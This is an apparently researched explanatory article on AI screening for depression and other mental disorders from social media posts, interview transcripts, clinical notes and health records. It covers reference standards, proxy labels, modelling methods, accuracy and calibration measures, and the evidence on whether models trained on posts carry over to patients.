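# AI screening for mental disorders in clinical transcripts, interview notes and health records

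## Screening, diagnosis and how software reads text for signs of mental disorder

AI screening for mental disorders uses software to look for signs of conditions such as depression in language. The language may be the patient's own, in a social media post or the transcript of a recorded interview, or a clinician's, in interview notes or an electronic health record (EHR). An EHR is a digital file that combines a patient's coded diagnoses and prescriptions with free-text notes. Most of the methods come from work on social media. In *Natural language processing applied to mental illness detection*, Zhang, Schoene and colleagues (2022) reviewed 399 studies from 2012 to 2021. Of these, 81% used social media posts, 7% used interviews and 6% used health records.

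Clinicians identify only 50% of patients with major depression, according to *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) from the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care. Software that reads existing conversations and notes might find some of the others. But notes also contain signs of the clinician's own suspicions, such as a referral, an antidepressant or an extra question about sleep, and a model can score well by detecting these signs. It is often hard to tell whether a model has detected the patient's condition or only what a clinician already suspected.

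### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Screening means testing many people to find those who need a fuller assessment. The USPSTF recommends depression screening for all adults who have no diagnosed mental disorder and show no recognised signs of one. A positive result is not a diagnosis. The panel wants every positive screen to lead to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis, establish how severe the symptoms are and look for other psychological problems.

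Diagnosis is a clinician's finding that a person meets the criteria for a disorder, after considering other explanations. The main criterion for major depression in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is at least two weeks of persistent sadness or loss of interest in everyday activities. A patient who is low, tired and sleeping badly might instead have a thyroid disorder or be reacting to a new medicine. Even when a patient has a confirmed depressive episode, it takes additional interviews to establish whether the episode belongs to major depressive disorder, bipolar disorder or persistent depressive disorder (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*).

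Severity rating measures how bad the symptoms are, often in someone whose diagnosis is already clear. A clinician might repeat the rating every few weeks to see whether a treatment is working. Prediction estimates the risk of a future event, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt, which can be high even in someone who is well today. Nobody can check a prediction until time has passed.

Experts disagree about whether screening for depression helps. The USPSTF judges that it has a moderate net benefit. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025) strongly recommends against screening all adults with a questionnaire and a cut-off score, although it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. One trial suggested that screening probably has little or no effect on symptoms or quality of life, and the results of two others were too uncertain to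 support firm conclusions. The Canadian panel estimates that if 100 patients fill in a common questionnaire, 9 people with depression will screen positive and 2 will screen negative, while 13 people without it will screen positive and 76 will screen negative. So 13 of the 22 positives are false alarms. A program that perfectly reproduced the questionnaire's results from text alone would produce the same false alarms.

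Research on software has mostly simplified screening and diagnosis. In *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, Gong, Dai and colleagues examined 229 datasets released between 2001 and 2025 and found that most use yes-or-no labels for a person or a post. They point out that clinicians put more weight on severity, the course of symptoms and risk.

### Reference standards

An accuracy figure shows how closely a tool's results match a reference standard. Four kinds of reference standard are common in this field, and they measure different things.

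Self-report questionnaires are the cheapest way to screen. The nine items of the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) correspond to the nine DSM symptoms of major depression, and respondents score each from 0 to 3 by how often it has bothered them in the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual positive screen. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm. Both measure what a person reports, which can differ from what a clinician would conclude. Someone in chronic pain could score 3 for poor sleep, 3 for tiredness, 2 for appetite and 2 for concentration, and reach 10 without having low mood or loss of interest, at least one of which is required for a diagnosis of major depression. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pooled 44,503 participants. Those with major depression averaged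 13 and those without it averaged 4, but the scores overlapped enough that any cut-off misclassifies some people.

On clinician-rated scales such as the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS), a trained rater scores the symptoms after talking to the patient. The rater can account for signs the patient does not mention, like visible sadness. These scales measure severity, and a high score does not establish which disorder the patient has.

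Structured diagnostic interviews come closest to a diagnosis, and they are either semi-structured or fully structured. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2018) compares a semi-structured interview to a guided diagnostic conversation, in which the interviewer can add questions and use clinical judgement. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word and adds nothing, so a lay person can conduct it.

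The choice between semi-structured and fully structured interviews changes the results considerably. Negeri and colleagues pooled data from 100 studies of the PHQ-9. Against semi-structured interviews, a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 85% of people with major depression and 85% of people without it. Across the range of cut-offs, the share of depressed people whom the questionnaire caught was a median of 21% higher in studies with semi-structured interviews than in those with fully structured ones, even though the questionnaire was the same. The measured accuracy of software therefore also depends partly on the interview used as the reference, and two systems tested against different references are hard to rank.

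Health records contain many diagnosis codes, but a code for depression shows only that a clinician recorded the diagnosis, for treatment or for billing. A missing code may mean that the patient was well or that nobody asked. If clinicians identify only half of major depression, a model that matched the codes perfectly would miss the other half, yet look flawless when tested against those codes. Including patients already in treatment also makes a study's task easier than real screening. Negeri and colleagues left out people from psychiatric settings and people already identified as having symptoms, because screening is meant to find depression that nobody has recognised.

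### How the research began on social media

The earliest work involved no AI. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) traces it to November 1999, when psychiatrists followed posts in the psychiatry section of a Norwegian web forum. In 2009 and 2010, another team looked for first-year students whose Facebook updates mentioned symptoms of depression, then screened those who agreed. Students who posted about symptoms were more than twice as likely to be at risk.

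Statistical models arrived in 2013 with *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, by De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues. The researchers paid online workers 90 cents each to complete the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire, and asked them to share their Twitter names. Of the 1,583 people who took part, 476 were included in the final sample. The paper describes all 476 as having reported a diagnosis of depression with a recent onset, although only 171 scored high on the questionnaire and 305 scored low. The researchers collected a year of each person's posts, which for the high scorers was the year before the reported onset, and measured features such as posting at night, negative emotion and mentions of antidepressants. Their model predicted which group a person belonged to with 70% accuracy, a modest result given that labelling everyone as low-scoring would have been right 64% of the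 time.

Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman (2014), in *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter*, used a much faster method than recruiting people one questionnaire at a time. They searched a large collection of tweets for phrases like "I was diagnosed with depression", removed jokes and quotations by hand, and downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each remaining user. They found 441 users who reported a diagnosis of depression and 394 who reported bipolar disorder, and used 5,728 random accounts for comparison. When their model wrongly flagged 10% of the comparison accounts, it identified 48% of the depression group.

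A statement of this kind is a proxy label, an easily collected stand-in for a diagnosis. Membership of a depression forum is another. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledged that their method reached only people willing to talk publicly about a private matter, that it did not verify any diagnosis, and that the comparison group probably contained hundreds of people with the same conditions. Later studies were often less careful. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018. Labels came from community or network ties in 25 of them, self-disclosure in 17, screening questionnaires in 14, and diagnosis codes from health records in one. In 33 of the 75, the researchers took their first proxy at face value.

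The reasons were mostly practical. Posts were public and plentiful, whereas privacy law and consent rules restrict access to clinical text. Gong and colleagues found that datasets up to 2025 still rely mainly on self-disclosure, community membership or other weak labels. Researchers can find out whether models trained this way recognise illness in patients only by testing them on patients.

### One sentence, four techniques

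If a patient told an interviewer, "I can't sleep and I don't enjoy anything any more," a clinician would recognize two symptoms of depression, insomnia and loss of pleasure. Researchers have four main ways of turning such a sentence into a result with software.

The oldest way for software to read text for signs of mental disorder is to count words by category. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that psychologists have used for decades, checks each word against lists for categories such as anger or positive emotion, then reports the percentage of words in each category. In a ten-word sentence, two uses of "I" would count as 20% first-person singular pronouns, and one use of "enjoy", which a list of positive words would include, would count as 10% positive emotion.

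A logistic regression then turns the percentages into a probability. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get *z*, and computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training sets the weights to the values that best separate people with the label from people without it. If, for example, the constant is −2 and the weights are +0.1 for "I" and −0.1 for positive emotion, *z* is −2 + 2 − 1 = −1, and the probability of depression is 27%. Without the entry for "enjoy" it would be 50%. The patient's clearest statement of lost pleasure lowered the score because "enjoy" was counted as positive emotion despite the "don't".

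Such errors matter less in long texts, where they tend to average out. LIWC's *How It Works* calls the program a relatively crude instrument and advises scepticism about any text shorter than 25 to 50 words. The program's great advantage is that anyone can inspect its word lists and weights. However, the patterns behind those weights do not always hold in other populations. Earlier studies linked depression to frequent use of "I", but *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* (2025), a study of Korean-speaking patients with bipolar disorder, found no significant link between first-person pronouns and the severity of depression. One likely reason is that Korean speakers often leave the pronoun out. Negative emotion words were associated with depression in the same patients.

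A sentence embedding replaces the counts with a list of several hundred numbers, produced by a neural network trained on a large amount of text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Nothing gives me pleasure and I lie awake" shares few words with the patient's sentence, yet the two would have similar embeddings. Researchers can feed the numbers into the same logistic regression, or compare them with the embedding of a questionnaire item. The numbers are harder to interpret than word counts because no single number stands for sleep or pleasure. A sentence and its negation can also get similar embeddings because they share a topic.

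Another method is to fine-tune a transformer, a neural network that represents each word in the light of the words around it, so that "enjoy" after "don't" gets a different representation from "enjoy" alone. Developers first train the network on general text, typically by hiding words and having it predict them. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples, adjusting its internal weights until its output matches the labels as well as possible. Given the patient's sentence, the network outputs a single probability. This method can capture negation and phrasing that word counts miss, but it can also pick up anything else that correlates with the label. For example, if the training posts from depressed users came from a depression forum, the network may learn to recognise the forum's vocabulary.

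The newest approach uses a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. It can work without labelled examples. A researcher might instruct it to score each PHQ-8 item from 0 to 3, quote the words that support each score, and mark an item as unknown if evidence is missing. A good answer here would list sleep problems and loss of interest as present but leave their scores open, because the patient did not mention how often the symptoms occur or when they began. A poor answer would score both items 3 and read just as fluently. The output may also change with the wording of the instructions. The model generates a statement such as "80% likely" as text, so the figure may not match how often the model is right.

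### Measuring performance

The invented example below illustrates the usual measures. In it, a model has processed interview transcripts from 100 people and given each person a probability of depression. A semi-structured interview, the reference standard, found that 20 of them had depression.

| Model's stated probability | With depression | Without depression | Share with depression |
|---|---|---|---|
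| 90% | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| 60% | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| 30% | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| 10% | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Suppose the clinic flags the 30 people at 50% or above. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it leaves unflagged (65 of 80, or 81%). Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who have the condition (15 of 30, or 50%). It depends heavily on how common the condition is among the people tested. Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is 80%, the same as it would be if the system flagged nobody.

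F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60. Computer scientists report it often. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper on medical AI, criticizes F1 because it leaves out true negatives, the healthy people a system correctly does not flag. If the clinic tested 900 more people without depression and the model flagged none of them, specificity would rise from 81% to 98% but F1 would stay at 0.60.

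All of these figures usually change with the threshold. If the clinic flagged everyone at 30% or above, sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 60%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and the person with depression has the higher score in the equivalent of 1,327.5 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

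Severity ratings need a different measure, usually the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's score and the true one. An error of 4 points on the PHQ-9 can be harmless when the true score is 20 but can move someone across the cut-off when it is 8.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the condition is present, and here it is poor. Only 60% of the people given a 90% probability have depression, and the probabilities for the whole group add up to 33.5 cases when there are 20. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it depends only on ranking. If the predicted probabilities were 60%, 40%, 15% and 4% instead, the model would be perfectly calibrated and its AUROC would still be 0.83. According to the 2024 guidance, miscalibration can lead to systematic overtreatment or undertreatment, and studies report calibration less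 often than ranking measures. Gong and colleagues find much the same in mental health research, where the standard metrics dominate even for tasks such as sorting patients by risk.

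## What carries over from social media posts to patients

Three things from social media research could carry over to clinics: trained models, the language markers they rely on, and the general method. Carrying over a trained model means running it unchanged on a patient's words. A marker is a pattern in language, such as more negative words among people with depression, and it can hold in a new setting even where a model built on it fails. The method is to collect labelled text, turn it into numbers and fit a classifier, which a hospital could repeat from scratch on its own documents. The evidence for carryover is poor for trained models, mixed for markers and best for the method.

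### One complaint in four documents

Suppose a woman has slept badly for three weeks. The invented examples below show how her complaint might appear in four kinds of text.

| | Social media post | Interview transcript | Interview note | Health record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The woman | The woman and an interviewer | A clinician | Many clinicians, billing staff and software |
| Audience | Friends or strangers | The interviewer | The clinician and close colleagues | Other services, insurers, sometimes courts |
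| Purpose | Sympathy, company or a joke | To answer a question | To keep what matters for a decision | To continue care, bill for it and document it |
| Timing | Whenever she feels like posting | At an appointment | During the appointment or soon after | Over years |
| "I can't sleep" | "3am again, can't sleep lol" | "I can't sleep. Well, I drop off about four." | "Initial insomnia for 3 weeks. Denies low mood." | A code for insomnia, a prescription for sleeping tablets, and the note's wording pasted into two later visits |

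The patient chose what to post about, so if she had not mentioned sleep, a reader would learn very little about how she sleeps. In the interview, somebody asked her about it. The clinician's note has no "I" in it because the clinician replaced her sentence with a technical term. The note also contains the words "low mood", but only to record that she said her mood was fine. A word-counting model fitted to posts would find none of the pronouns it relies on in the note, and might count "low mood" as a symptom.

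A prescription in a health record shows what a clinician thought was wrong. Social media posts contain fewer signs of a clinician's judgement, since no clinician writes them, but they still contain some. When the training label is a tweet saying "I was diagnosed with depression", the label is a second-hand report of a clinician's conclusion, and the same person's other tweets may mention tablets and appointments. A model trained on such people may be best at recognising those already in care.

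Timing affects the labels too. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that researchers attach a single self-disclosed diagnosis to posts from a period of variable length. Someone who disclosed a diagnosis in March could have been well for most of the year that the posts cover. The PHQ-8, by contrast, covers the past two weeks.

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The wording can change, as when "I can't sleep" becomes "initial insomnia". The share of people with the condition can also change. Half the people in a research dataset may have depression, a higher share than in most general practices. The meaning of the label can change too, as when a model trained to identify people who follow a depression forum is used to find patients who meet the criteria for depression. A clinic can correct for a different share of cases by adjusting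 the model's probabilities, but this doesn't fix a model trained on the wrong label, because that model ranks patients in the wrong order and the adjustment keeps the same order.

### Trained models tested on patients

The most direct test concerns schizophrenia, a disorder whose symptoms include hallucinations and delusions. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, built three classifiers from Twitter data, each with a proxy label that earlier researchers had used:

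- The affiliation model treated 861 followers of a schizophrenia support organisation as people with schizophrenia.
- The self-report model used 412 people who had tweeted that they had the diagnosis.
- For the appraised self-report model, two psychiatrists read the disclosures of 635 users, each with the ten posts before and after it, and the researchers kept the 153 users whose disclosures looked genuine.

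The comparison users came from a random sample of Twitter users and were matched on language and number of posts, followers and accounts followed. The researchers left out anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia, which probably made the groups easier to tell apart.

They then recruited 88 patients with a clinical diagnosis and 55 healthy volunteers whom clinicians had screened, and asked for their Facebook or Twitter archives. They trained a fourth model, the patient model, on about 80% of these people and tested all four models on the remaining 29. The models used the same kinds of features: the 500 most frequent words and short phrases, plus LIWC categories.

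The table compares performance on those 29 people with performance in cross-validation, where researchers repeatedly train on part of a dataset and test on the rest. The counts of people flagged are calculated from the rates that Ernala and colleagues report.

| Model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC on the 29 | Patients flagged (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
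| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The models' ranking on patients was almost the reverse of their ranking in cross-validation. The affiliation model went from first to last, and the patient model from last to first. The appraised model caught one more patient than the patient model, but only because it flagged nearly everyone.

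An AUROC of 0.20 is worse than chance, which would give about 0.5. The model rated the healthy person as more likely to have schizophrenia than the patient in 80% of pairs, so it had apparently detected a real difference but scored it in the wrong direction. Its strongest signs of schizophrenia included "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks", and "stigma" also counted towards the diagnosis. Campaigners write this way, and the followers of a support organisation probably include carers, professionals and charities. Swearing counted against schizophrenia, and at least one patient swore a great deal. The model also flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked, in the researchers' paraphrase, "use my phone in day mode because I am mentally ill". The appraised model made a different kind of error when it missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

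The study has serious weaknesses. The test included only nine healthy people, so each one moves specificity by 11 percentage points. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.28 to 0.74 for the appraised model and 0.67 to 0.97 for the patient model, so the gap between the two models could be much smaller than it looks.

The difference in platforms is a bigger problem. All three proxy datasets came from Twitter, but 99% of the posts from the patients and healthy volunteers came from Facebook. Some of the proxy models' losses may therefore reflect the switch to Facebook, which didn't affect the patient model. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing the language of the two platforms on a scale where 1 means identical. They got 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy volunteers, and judged the platforms equivalent. But they treated 0.91 on a similar measure,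 between the affiliation data and the patient data, as evidence of domain shift, so 0.84 is weak evidence that the platforms are equivalent.

The patient model may also have distinguished patients from healthy volunteers partly by platform. Twitter data came from 42% of the volunteers but 17% of the patients, so telling tweets from Facebook updates would have helped the model classify people.

I still expect a better study to confirm the main finding, at least for the affiliation model, because its errors make sense given who follows a support organisation.

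The test was also easier than clinical use would be, because the patients' texts were still social media posts. The models failed even without the switch to transcripts or notes.

Tests of that harder kind are hard to find. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a model on posts and then run it unchanged on clinical text, though one may exist in the medical literature. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), an overview of the field, still lists the clinical validity of these models as an open question.

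### From one platform to another

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved from one social media platform to another. This move should be easier than a move to clinical text, since people are still writing about themselves for an online audience. The researchers also found several confounding factors, meaning differences between people with and without depression other than the depression itself, that can make a model appear to work better than it does.

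*AI in the Wild* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67 studies from 2022 to 2025. Only five trained a model on one platform and tested it on another, and only 7.4% used labels from clinicians or medical records. Most of the studies classified single posts, which is easier than classifying people. The average correlation between prediction and label was 0.75 for yes-or-no judgements about posts, 0.53 for those about users and 0.25 for the severity of a user's depression. Clinics screen people, so the two figures for users are more relevant to them.

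A more recent audit found large drops in performance on other platforms, but the cause is unclear. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) fine-tuned four transformers on 35,556 posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. The AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out posts from the same collection, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.70 on Reddit comments and to about 0.60 on tweets. Two of the four models had previously been trained on data from the Reddit collection, but they also scored no higher than 0.70 there.

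Nobody had labelled the Reddit comments or the tweets for mental disorders. They had emotion labels, which Pall and Yadav converted: sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became depression, fear became anxiety, and anger became stress. Under this scheme, a comment expressing disappointment with a film would count as depression, and a model that reasonably labelled it normal would be scored as wrong. The share of "depression" comments that the models caught was about 80 percentage points lower on Reddit than in the original collection, which is roughly what one would expect if they were labelling everyday disappointment as normal.

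Pall and Yadav argue that the labels did not cause the losses, because the losses stayed similar when they regrouped the categories in three other ways. But every regrouping started from the same emotion labels, so the labels could still be a cause. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words in the training collection, 14 in the Reddit comments and 19 in the tweets. The training collection already combined several platforms, so a change of platform may not have been the main cause of the losses.

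The models had become badly overconfident. On Twitter, the average gap between their confidence and their actual accuracy was 50 to 54 percentage points. Pall and Yadav tried two repairs. One was temperature scaling, a form of recalibration that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant using a labelled tenth of the new data, which cut the average calibration error by 88% but barely changed the ranking, and so the AUROC.

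They then used the same tenth, 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets, to fine-tune the models further. This raised the AUROC by 0.216 on average, although they ran the experiment only once per model and platform. Part of the gain probably came from the models learning what the new labels meant. The two highest scores after fine-tuning, 0.96 on Twitter and 0.93 on Reddit, came from models already trained to recognise emotions.

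For a clinic, this implies that recalibration can bring a model's probabilities closer to observed rates but cannot fix a poor ranking of patients, whereas a few hundred local examples might. Those examples would be slow to collect, because labelling a patient properly takes a diagnostic interview, rather than the seconds it takes to label a tweet.

Some transfers do appear to work. *StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a model trained on posts from Reddit communities for depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and reports an F1 of 81% on Dreaddit, which contains posts about stress in more ordinary situations. Related conditions may well share language online. But the model was trained and tested on posts, so the result has little bearing on clinical notes or interviews.

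### Markers that point the same way

Individual linguistic markers could carry over to patients even if a whole model does not. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, looked for such markers in 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from general ones. A logistic regression on 13 simple features, covering emotional tone, first-person pronouns and text structure, distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95.

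Utsa then measured 12 of the 13 features, leaving out emojis because speech has none, in 35 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a research collection in which a virtual character questions volunteers. Seventeen interviewees had high PHQ-8 scores and 18 had low ones. Nine of the 12 features differed between the two groups in the same direction as on Reddit, but only three were statistically significant in both places: more negative language, less positive language and a more negative tone overall. The rate of first-person pronouns, the strongest predictor on Reddit, differed in the same direction in the interviews, but not significantly.

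The three disagreements are easy to explain. Two concerned length, as anxious people wrote longer posts than the comparison group, whereas distressed interviewees said less than the others. The third concerned punctuation, which in a transcript is added by the person or software that transcribed the speech.

The 75% agreement is weaker evidence of real psychological signals than Utsa suggests. If each feature's direction were a coin toss, nine or more of the 12 would agree about 7% of the time. The features also overlap heavily, which makes chance agreement more likely. A text with more negative words, for example, nearly always has a more negative tone. The labels also differ. The Reddit label is membership of an anxiety forum, while the interview label comes from a depression questionnaire, so the shared markers indicate general distress at most.

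Agreement in direction also does not show that a marker can diagnose individuals accurately. The averages of two groups can differ in the same way while individual scores overlap a great deal. The largest difference Utsa reports for any of the 12 markers is 0.92 standard deviations. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would miss about 32% of the distressed people and wrongly flag about 32% of the others.

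A full model could do better by combining markers, but only if their weights suited the new setting. The Reddit model raises a person's anxiety score when they write more. Distressed people said less in the interviews, so this weighting would push the scores in the wrong direction. Utsa did not run the classifier on the interviews, so its accuracy there is unknown.

A marker can change direction between proxy labels for the same disorder. In the schizophrenia study by Ernala and colleagues, "I'm" counted against the diagnosis in the affiliation model, counted towards it in the appraised self-report model, and had almost no weight in the patient model. Markers can also vary between racial groups and between languages. Korean speakers, for example, can drop pronouns.

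Emotional tone seems the marker most likely to carry over from posts to transcripts, because both are in the person's own words. It is much less likely to carry over to notes, because a clinician's account of a cheerful patient with severe arthritis will be full of words such as "pain" and "loss".

### Repeating the method on clinical text

The patient model in the schizophrenia study used the same kinds of features as the models that failed, but it learned from different people, whose diagnoses researchers had established in a different way. This suggests that the method can work with better data, although the evidence is weak because it comes from only 29 people and the model may have relied on a shortcut.

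The evidence on depression is broader. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, pooled studies that had measured depression independently of the text, with a questionnaire, an interview or a clinical diagnosis. It excluded studies that used only social media, partly because the labels in many of them come from the same posts that the model reads. Its results therefore show how the method performs on other kinds of text, but not whether it works better on posts or interviews.

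Across 43 studies, the average accuracy was 80%. It was 84% for structured clinical interviews, 79% for messages and similar communication, 75% for answers to open-ended questions and 70% for exchanges with therapists. The last figure comes from two studies and could plausibly be anywhere between 50% and 84%. The researchers tested characteristics one at a time, including the language, the type of features and the type of model. Only the source of the text significantly predicted accuracy, and it explained only 13.6% of the variation between studies.

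Fisher and colleagues suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression. If they are right, a model that performs well on structured interviews may do so partly because of the interviewer's questions, and it may do worse on conversations in which nobody asks about mood.

These averages probably overstate how well the models perform, because where a study had tried several models, the analysis used the best one. Accuracy can also be high simply because most people in a sample are well. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 71% in the 16 studies where it could be calculated.

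One study in the analysis, De Hond and colleagues (2024), comes unusually close to routine care. It applied a model to emails that people with cancer had sent to their care teams, with diagnosis codes from health records as the reference standard. The dataset contained 127 cases of depression among 4,070. The model was right 92.5% of the time, but labelling nobody as depressed would have been right 97% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.54, and it found only 13% of the cases. The emails or the labels could explain the poor results, because people writing to a cancer team may have little reason to mention their mood, and the codes would have missed any depression that no clinician had recorded.

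Domain shift also affects models trained on clinical text. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) tested publicly available models that had near-perfect results on two collections of interviews. Without further training, the models performed substantially worse on other collections. A model that works on one hospital's interviews could likewise perform worse on another's.

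Building in clinical knowledge may help. *EmoTrack* (2026) describes a system that estimates the severity of depression from clinical features and the meaning of what the client says. After training on DAIC-WOZ, it was tested unchanged on an extended version, E-DAIC, where it came second among the methods compared and did much better than those that relied on training alone. One possible reason is that a symptom such as insomnia stays the same when the wording changes. But the two collections are closely related, and moving to ordinary consultations would be a much bigger change.

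## Screening from transcripts of interviews and consultations

Like a social media post, a transcript contains the patient's own words. But software usually produces the transcript and makes mistakes. The interviewer's questions also influence what the patient says and can reveal what the interviewer already knows.

### From a recording to a score

Speech recognition software first turns the recording into text. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate, which is the number of words it substitutes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If a patient says "I can't sleep", the rate is 33% whether the software writes "I can sleep", which reverses the meaning, or "well I can't sleep", which a clinician would read the same way as the original. The rate is therefore only a rough measure of how much meaning has been lost.

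The error rates of automatic transcription vary widely between recordings. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, report 15.3% for participants' speech in one set of research interviews. Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, estimate 45.2% for primary care visits, based on 92 visits that also had manual transcripts. They think this estimate is too high because the manual transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about non-speech sounds, which software would not reproduce. They also cite poor audio quality, but that causes real errors, so it doesn't make the estimate too high.

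Some transcription errors look like ordinary speech. In one transcript that Watawana and colleagues reproduce, the interviewer appears to say "Thanks for watching!", a phrase the software may have learned from video subtitles. In another, the interviewer seems to ask a participant who is in therapy, "Do you feel like they're possessive?" The participant replies that it is very useful, so the interviewer almost certainly asked about therapy.

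On average, transcription errors seem to affect the final score less than these examples suggest. In *Reading between the Lines*, Braun, Rüggeberg and colleagues (2026) studied 154 German speakers at a dementia screening service, all wearing surgical masks. One LLM rated their depression from 0 to 4 with an average error of 0.61 points on human transcripts and 0.60 on automatic ones, although the automatic ones also showed the length of pauses. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) found that switching from manual to automatic transcripts changed a median of 5% of screening decisions, and 37% with the combination of model and prompt it affected most.

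*Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a separate study from Braun's similarly titled one, found more errors in the transcripts of people whose thinking clinicians had rated as more disorganised. The correlation was weak (0.24), but it suggests that transcripts are less reliable for some of the people with the most severe symptoms.

The next step is to separate the speakers. Software groups stretches of audio by voice, then identifies which voice belongs to the patient. If it makes a mistake, it can attribute a doctor's question about hopelessness to the patient. Chen and colleagues used a program that identified roles correctly 95% of the time when the voices were already properly separated. Other researchers assume that whoever talks most is the patient.

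Long conversations then have to fit into the model. Many older transformers read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), while the average visit in the primary care study was 2,374 tokens long. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues cut each transcript into pieces of 128 tokens, computed an embedding for each piece and averaged the embeddings. An average visit makes about 19 pieces, so a single remark about hopelessness has little influence on the result. In *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) scored overlapping pieces separately, averaged the scores and found that shorter pieces helped their models catch more cases.

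Processing a whole transcript at once does not necessarily work better than splitting it into pieces. In the primary care study, a transformer that could take in 4,096 tokens had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.740 for the method that averaged across pieces.

Another option is to divide the conversation by symptom. *The MADRS Pipeline* (Fodor, Ócsai and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to sort interview passages into the ten symptoms of the MADRS, a clinician-rated depression scale. GPT-4.1 did this almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.62. The task was fairly easy because the interviewers followed a published guide with set questions for each symptom. Routine medical consultations follow no such guide and often mix physical complaints, prescriptions and personal problems, so their passages would probably be harder to sort.

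Finally, the system scores the text. It may give one probability of depression for the whole conversation, or rate each symptom and add up the ratings. Rating symptoms works best when somebody has asked about them.

### Interviews designed to bring out symptoms

*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) distinguishes language elicited by an assessment from language people produce in everyday life. Most research on transcripts uses elicited language. The paper argues that models trained on it suit settings where someone is already assessing the patient, and that an automatic estimate adds the least in those settings.

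The best-known collection is DAIC-WOZ, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz. It contains 189 interviews with American volunteers, some of them military veterans. A person in another room controlled the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie, by choosing from 191 set prompts. These include questions about sleep and therapy, expressions of sympathy, and noises such as "uh huh". The volunteers completed the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 57 (30%) scored 10 or more. An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 interviews, including 86 in which software alone ran Ellie. The labels in both collections are questionnaire scores rather than diagnoses.

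*SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published result on E-DAIC. Its system estimates all eight PHQ-8 items and adds them up. On the 56 test interviews, its average error was 3.3 points out of 24, compared with about 5.4 for a model that gives nearly everyone the average score. Almost all of the improvement came from the words, since the error was 3.4 with the transcript alone, while sound or video alone was no better than guessing the average.

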